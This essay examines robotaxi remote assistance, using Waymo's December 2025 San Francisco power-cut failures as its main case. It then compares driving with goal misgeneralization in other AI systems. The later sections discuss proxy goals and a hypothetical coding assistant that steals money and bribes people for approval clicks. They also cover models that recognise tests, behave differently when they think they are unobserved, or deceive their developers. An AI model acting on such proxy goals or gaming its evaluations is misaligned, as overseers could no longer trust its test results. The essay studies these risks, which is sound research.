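The companies maintain that the software remains the driver and that helpers only advise. Waymo adds that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Koopman (2026) replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the robotaxi and the helper together are acceptably safe. Both positions can be correct, because the software can do all the steering while a helper makes the decision that determines whether the manoeuvre is safe.

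Koopman argues that the combination works only if four conditions hold.

A remote helper is useful only if the car detects that it can't handle a situation and requests help.

**The remote helper must understand the scene.** The live view may not be enough, because the helper may need to know whether a person on the ground tripped or was hit, or whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.

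**The helper must have the time and means to act.** Koopman thinks a remote helper could need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene, while traffic keeps moving. Company policy may also forbid the one action that would help, such as moving the car remotely.

**Helpers must rarely make mistakes that the car can't catch.** Software can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist, but it can't easily catch a wrong answer about a situation it couldn't resolve itself. This is why the helper's error at the school bus in Austin could happen even though the companies say their cars ignore dangerous advice. Waymo decertifies and retrains helpers who make a mistake, but it has not published an error rate. If its cars requested help with one safety-critical decision every 1,000 miles and helpers got one in 1,000 wrong, there would be about four wrong answers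 a week.

### Why a model can be confident when it is wrong

The first condition is the hardest to meet, because a network's confidence doesn't measure how familiar a scene is. Take a network that classifies roads as dry or wet. It computes a score for each, and converts the difference s between the scores into a probability:

1/(1 + e^(−s))

If a network can label a road only "dry" or "wet", with no option for "ice", a road whose two scores differ by 2 gets a label with 88% confidence. In many networks, the difference keeps growing roughly linearly as the input moves away from the training data. An icy road might lie ten times as far from the boundary between dry and wet as the first road, giving a difference of 20 and more than 99.9999% confidence in one of the two labels.

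Engineers can instead train several networks on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. This works best when the networks have no shared reason to make the same mistake. If all of them have learned to set off when the neighbouring cars do, they will all choose to go when the next lane gets a green arrow, and the check will miss the error. A scene can also look ordinary and still require unusual behaviour, as the worker with the stop sign shows.

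Recent driving studies give little reason to think developers have solved this. Bai and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues found weaknesses in recognising danger, which is a bad sign because a car that asks for help also has to recognise unfamiliar scenes.

False alarms would also burden the helpers. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and a detector checks one scene per mile. Unfamiliar scenes come up once in 10,000 miles, and the detector catches 95% of them but also raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary scenes. Each week it would send helpers about 40,000 false alarms and 380 unfamiliar scenes, and miss another 20 unfamiliar scenes. More than 99% of requests would need no intervention, so helpers might get into the habit of approving them. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more unfamiliar scenes.

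### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The software had an appropriate rule for the situation and mostly followed it, but sometimes a car also asked a helper to confirm that it could go.

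In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described what followed. Some traffic signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars crossed dark signals without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for remote help rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

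The filing also weakens Waymo's claim that helpers only advise, because it states that the cars "wait until their requests are addressed" before entering such a junction.

The city's emergency services had trouble reaching Waymo. Dispatchers made 31 calls to its first-responder hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). One staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and says it undercounted because staff had more urgent work. The Voice of San Francisco reports that at a later hearing, a city supervisor contrasted the long hold with the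 30-second response that a new state law requires.

The backlog can't explain everything, because the first firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 pm and had to move a Waymo out of the way more than two hours before requests surged. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers handling an earlier emergency spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response.

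Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help to proceed. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo notes that some of the 1,593 stops were ordinary waits in traffic, but the city can't check how many because Waymo keeps the location and duration of each stop confidential.

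The reason the helpers fell behind is unclear. Seven thousand crossings over 11 hours is about 11 a minute, and if each had taken 30 seconds of a helper's time, five or six people could have kept up on average. The requests may have come in bursts or taken much longer than usual, or too few helpers may have had the right certification. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and this could have delayed requests and answers.

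A small excess of requests can cause long delays. If helpers can answer 60 requests a minute and 66 arrive, 180 are waiting after half an hour, and each new one takes three minutes to reach a helper. Stopped cars then make the delays worse. In an article for Stanford CIS, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. He doubts that a system that treats each car as independent can do this easily.

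Safety estimates often make the same assumption. Suppose each of the 829 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the rest. On average, about eight would need help at once, and more than 20 would need it less than one time in 5,000, so 20 helpers would seem to be plenty. But if a power cut raised the chance to 20% for every car, about 166 would need help at once. Years of normal operation could confirm the 1% rate very precisely without providing any evidence about the rate during a power cut.

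For the same reason, the 1,593 stops are evidence from a single event, and a larger fleet makes such events bigger but not more frequent. On 4 July 2026, Waymos were again stuck in congestion they had helped cause, this time in holiday gridlock, and some ran out of battery before it cleared, according to Clark (2026) in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*.

Waymo's fix relied on information from outside the car. Staff can now mark a region as being without power so that cars there request fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in these requests triggers an alert. This should reduce the load on helpers, but it also removes a check on the model's decisions at junctions the cars cross without requesting confirmation.

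### Measuring the model's share

A fleet's record alone can't show how good the model is without its helpers. Let a be the share of situations in which the car asks for help, e its error rate when it doesn't ask, and h the error rate after help. Let m be the error rate the car would have if it had to decide alone in the situations where it now asks. The error rates with and without helpers are:

with help: (1 − a)e + ah

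without help: (1 − a)e + am

Suppose a fleet's cars request remote help in one of every 1,000 situations, and that help cuts their error rate in those situations from 10% to 0.1%. If they err in one in 100,000 of the other situations, the fleet makes about 11 errors per million situations with helpers and would make about 110 without them. Someone who sees only the lower figure can't tell whether the cars needed help.

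Companies could estimate m from their own logs. When Waymo's software settles a question before the helper answers, analysts can compare the two decisions. These are probably the easier cases, so for the others analysts would have to simulate what the car would have done without the helper's answer. If companies published the number of requests per mile, by type, and the share of answers that changed the car's plan, outsiders could estimate a. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would require reporting on remote assistance, which could make such figures public.

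The other parts need different tests. A developer could measure what operating limits contribute by running the model in shadow mode while people drive on the excluded roads and in the excluded weather. It could test maps by deleting or falsifying features in simulation and counting the extra errors. It could test hand-written rules by logging how often they override the model's path, then replaying those scenes with the rules switched off. Helpers also need to be tested with a simulated fleet that sends hundreds of requests at once while the mobile network fails, because real disasters would supply only a handful of results.

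## What driving can and cannot tell us about proxy goals in other AI systems

A company that lets an AI system write its software or manage its accounts trusts it because it behaved well in training and in tests. A developer trusts a driverless car for much the same reason. Many writers have compared the two kinds of system, but most have asked whether they can cope with unfamiliar situations. Few have looked carefully at what driving implies about proxy goals, which a system may pursue even if it copes with unfamiliar situations very well.

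### Who has drawn the comparison

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, published one of the fullest comparisons of self-driving cars and language models in IEEE Spectrum in 2023, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argues that a car guesses its next steering input much as a language model guesses the next word, from statistics of past data, and that neither understands the situation. She therefore expects both to fail in ways nobody predicts, to make poor judgments when information is missing, and to need constant retraining as the world changes. Her slides *Deploying AI* offer the same lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

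Cummings's most relevant example is a Cruise car that ran into the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. Cruise said that its model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected lidar data that correctly detected it. This estimate resembles a shortcut, because it works for most buses and fails for long ones. But the car misjudged where the bus was, which is different from pursuing the wrong goal. Some of Cummings's evidence is also out of date. She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, whereas Waymo's cars now have about half as many rear-end injury crashes as human drivers would.

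Koopman extends the lessons of driving to embodied AI, or machine learning in physical devices. According to Embedded Online Conference's *Embodied AI Safety*, his talk on the subject uses robotaxis as the worked example for household robots and smart medical devices. "Everyone is struggling with the safety of these devices", he told a trade conference in June 2026 (James, 2026). Carnegie Mellon University quotes him as saying of driverless lorries that the technology is very good at what it has practised and very bad at what it has never seen, a point that again concerns competence. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that existing policies for autonomous vehicles are insufficient for embodied AI, which is becoming capable across wider domains.

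Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have often treated driving as outside their field. In a 2020 interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), the researcher Andrew Critch recalled hearing many people say that self-driving navigation is not really AI safety. They used "AI safety" to mean preventing human extinction.

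Some posts on alignment forums connect driving to the safety of other AI systems. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) attributes the slow progress of driverless cars to the gap between average and worst-case performance. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile and there is one death per 100 million miles, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal. A commenter objected that drivers can correct most bad decisions with their next one, so life-or-death decisions are far rarer than 100 per mile. The post concludes that commercial pressure may produce AI systems that "appear safe, and almost always are safe" but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated.

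*What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that fixing problems as they come up cannot clear a long tail, a stronger claim that is close to Koopman's heavy tail ceiling. Its example is a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a failure. By its count, faults could occur in a trillion places, but this includes the same six subsystems in every possible order, and there are only about 1.2 billion different sets. One commenter objected that failures can be numerous without being likely. Another argued that a product only has to bring its failure rate below some threshold, which testing can achieve in some fields. Waymo's record fits the threshold view better, since its cars crash much less than human drivers even though new kinds of failure keep appearing.

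Stephen Casper of MIT comes closest to an argument about goals. He expects methods that detect goal misgeneralization to be useful for cars too, because any misaligned model does bad things on some inputs, and the task in both cases is to find those inputs. A commenter replied that cars drive unsafely because they are unable to drive perfectly, not because they choose to.

The recalls suggest that this contrast is too simple, because a car can recognise a stopped school bus and then drive on without choosing to do harm. A learned proxy goal could produce this behaviour, but the recall notices do not establish whether one did.

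### The argument in steps

An argument that coverage cannot rule out proxy goals runs as follows:

1. Training penalizes a system only for errors on the inputs it samples.
2. If a proxy goal leads to the same actions as the intended goal on all those inputs, training does not penalize it.
3. However much data developers collect, some inputs remain unsampled, and the two goals may lead to different actions on some of them.
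4. Coverage alone therefore cannot exclude the proxy goal.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it.

Steps 1 and 2 describe how training works and do not depend on evidence from driving. That evidence supports the first half of step 3, because fleets still meet situations they handle badly after hundreds of millions of miles, and some fixes have not lasted. It supports the second half much less, because experiments have not yet clearly shown a car competently pursuing a learned proxy goal.

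A proxy goal isn't likely just because coverage can't exclude it. Coverage can't exclude the rule "drive normally until 2040, then ignore red lights", since no recordings from 2040 exist, but nobody expects a network to learn that rule. For a proxy goal to be likely, something in training has to favour it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that when two versions of a network score equally well in training, which one emerges depends on chance and on the network's inductive biases (its tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others). We can learn little from the driving record about those tendencies in other kinds of network.

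Coverage does limit the harm from a surviving proxy, as long as conditions stay the same. Let q be the share of test situations in which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions. If a system passes 300 million independent tests without an error, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that q is below one in 100 million. Let q′ be the corresponding share after release. The expected harm per situation is then:

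q′ × (average harm when the system follows the proxy)

For a car on familiar roads, q′ is close to q, so a proxy that survived the tests would rarely matter. But if another AI system met such situations once in 1,000 cases after release, q′ would be at least 100,000 times as large as q, and the tests would not have revealed this. Whether the comparison with cars holds therefore depends on how far q′ can rise above q and how much harm one failure can do.

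### Proxy goals in games and language models

The evidence that training can favour a proxy comes from outside driving. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles competently. The training levels varied widely in other ways, but because the coin was never anywhere else, running to the end earned the same reward as seeking the coin.

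Langosco and colleagues then ran the kind of test that researchers could use on cars and green arrows. They trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. Random placement in just 2% of levels made agents much more likely to pursue the coin, and larger shares helped further. This is encouraging for developers who know which examples to add, but 2% is one training example in 50, while a dangerous situation on the road may come up once in a million.

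A maze game gave a less encouraging result. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner learned to head for the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and these agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. The proxy was often slightly wrong, but they may have kept it because going to the corner still brought them close to the cheese.

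In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training mazes gave the agent no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered, and more mazes of the same kind would not have helped.

Identifying a proxy can be difficult even with access to the network. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. An inspector who relied on the estimates would have wrongly concluded that the proxy was "reach the wall".

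Shah and colleagues describe an agent much like the hypothetical car that copies its neighbours. It had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, sometimes with a partner that visited them correctly, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, a fault nobody had designed it to show. It still steered skilfully round obstacles, but it kept collecting penalties and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it received its own penalties as an input. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck.

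In another of their games, agents collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved correctly because their training included periods without monsters, so in this case wider coverage did remove the proxy.

Language models can show a similar pattern. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which it asked for the values of an expression's two unknowns and then evaluated the expression. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was.

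These experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more systematic. It tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether knowing the pipeline is enough to predict the agent's behaviour. Such work investigates which goals training favours, a question that more driving miles cannot answer. How far the results apply to large language models is uncertain.

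With current language-model agents, it can be hard to tell a proxy goal from a faulty reward. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, warns that training on feedback may reward the appearance of a correct result rather than the result itself. Such training favours the wrong behaviour even on the inputs it samples, so more data of the same kind would reinforce the fault. Shah and colleagues found this ambiguity in InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. The model might have learned from harmless questions to always be informative, or its human raters might have preferred such advice.

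One possible remedy is to check each step of a model's work instead of only the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and does not show that step-by-step checking would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

### Where other systems may be harder to trust

A car has little control over which situations it meets. A car that would run a red light when the next lane gets a green arrow doesn't seek out green arrows. A system that plans towards a goal might seek out situations where it can get more of its proxy, and q′ would then be much larger than q. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant that has learned to make people click the button that accepts its code. At first, it gets the most clicks by writing good code, but a more capable version could get more by stealing money and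 bribing people. Shah and colleagues consider the story implausible as written but know of no technical reason that rules out a catastrophe of this kind.

One of their simulations contains a milder version. An agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As it became more skilful, it cut down nearly all of them and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. Its competence had taken it outside the conditions it had learned in. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that better planning can make a wrong goal more harmful, because the agent pursues it more competently.

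Other AI systems differ from cars partly in degree. A car that gave too much weight to keeping its distance from traffic might also be drawn to the empty lanes behind cones. Developers can also limit an AI system's options, as operators limit a car's roads, for example by giving an assistant no access to money so that it cannot pay bribes. But these limits help only while they remain in force. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* summarises the case for expecting trouble: developers train AI on tasks that are easy to grade, in settings where it can't cause a disaster, and it later gains options it never had in training.

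Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pointed out in reply to Casper that driving errors are also easier to recognise than a hidden goal. Car developers can get the correct answer to most questions about a road scene. An advanced AI, however, might learn to report what a person would say instead of what is true, and its developers might have no independent way to check. It might also understand that somebody is evaluating it, and behave differently once it believes it is free to act. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of behavioural tests can find violations in such a system, but that the results may fit several different underlying aims.

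Passing tests is weaker evidence that a model has no proxy goal if the model can recognise tests. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a proxy goal, which would cause a failure in one test in 1,000. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the probability falls to about half a per cent. But if the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, it would pass whether or not it had the proxy goal, so the probability stays at 10% however many tests the assessor runs. If it recognises 99% of tests, the proxy goal causes a failure in only one test in 100,000, and the assessor needs 300,000 tests without a failure to bring the probability down to half a per cent. Testing therefore becomes useless only if the model recognises almost every test.

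In other respects, software is easier to examine than driving. A tester can run a model on the same input thousands of times and change one word at a time, which nobody can do with a junction in traffic. Driving errors can also go unrecorded.

Another difference is that a fleet succeeds if its average risk is low, whereas ruling out a proxy goal requires showing that the system would not follow it in any situation, which no average can show. The best reply is that nobody needs to show this, because engineers accept bridges and aircraft that could fail, provided the expected harm is small enough, and they could judge AI systems the same way.

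The trouble with this reply is the size of the possible harm. Suppose a bad car crash kills ten people and a failure of some other system could kill ten million. For the same expected harm, that failure would have to be a million times rarer, and demonstrating this would take a million times as many clean tests. The 275 million miles in the RAND calculation would become the equivalent of 275 trillion. Assessors would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the system works or firm limits on what it can do. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* likewise concedes in its discussion that long-tail problems usually come from many failures with bounded consequences, but makes an exception for risks to human survival.

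### Where they may be easier to trust

Large general models have much broader knowledge than a network trained only on driving. A commenter on the same essay argued that an AI able to cause an existential catastrophe would have to generalize very well, since it could not have learned from a previous catastrophe of that kind. Such a system should also handle the long tail well. People can usually carry out a task after a short explanation, or at least tell when they can't do it safely, and the commenter expected an AI with similar reasoning and knowledge to do the same.

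However, a system can have an accurate model of what people want without pursuing it. The essay's author replied that even an AI with unlimited data and the best possible predictions would need a correct specification of what to aim for. Gopher's prompt instructed it to give the answer once all the values were known, but it still generated a question about what 6 was. Some driving models have written out a sensible action and then planned a different path. Neither example is strong evidence about current general models. Gopher is several generations old and had only ten examples to learn from, and the driving models may be poor at turning words into movements. The essay's author also gave alignment by default (without special effort) at least a 20% chance, so the two disagreed less than their arguments suggest.

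Developers might also use a general model's knowledge during training. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes having a language model give feedback to an agent, which could in principle penalize a proxy goal that the original reward failed to penalize. *CoinRun* (2023) proposes learning several hypotheses about the reward instead of settling on one. Shah and colleagues suggest that a system with several hypotheses could ask a human when they conflict. Like the disagreement checks for cars, this fails if every hypothesis is wrong in the same way, and the system may ask too often to be useful.

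Self-driving fleets became safer than human drivers on average without having encountered every situation, which is another reason for optimism. *how human like do safe ai motivations need to be* similarly argues that image classifiers may be reliable enough for real use, even outside their training distribution, although altered pictures that would not fool a person can fool them. AI motivations might likewise be strange in some ways and still safe enough.

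The analogy with driving works best when nothing is searching for the system's weak points. Pictures that fool a classifier may be rare among ordinary photographs, but an attacker can construct them. A capable planner might similarly find situations that score well on its proxy goal. The fleets also had operating limits, human helpers and the option of stopping, whereas an AI system that manages a power grid or a hospital's drug orders may have no equally safe way to stop.

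Researchers might still be able to detect a bad goal in a capable system in a way they could not in a car. Shah and colleagues expect the worst failures to involve a model that deceives its developers. Such a model must in some sense know that its actions are not what they intended, or it would have no reason to deceive them. Researchers could look for that knowledge inside the network, or use other models to expose it. A car that merely copies its neighbours may have no such knowledge. But Shah and colleagues also warn that using these tools to select models could produce one that deceives the tools as well.
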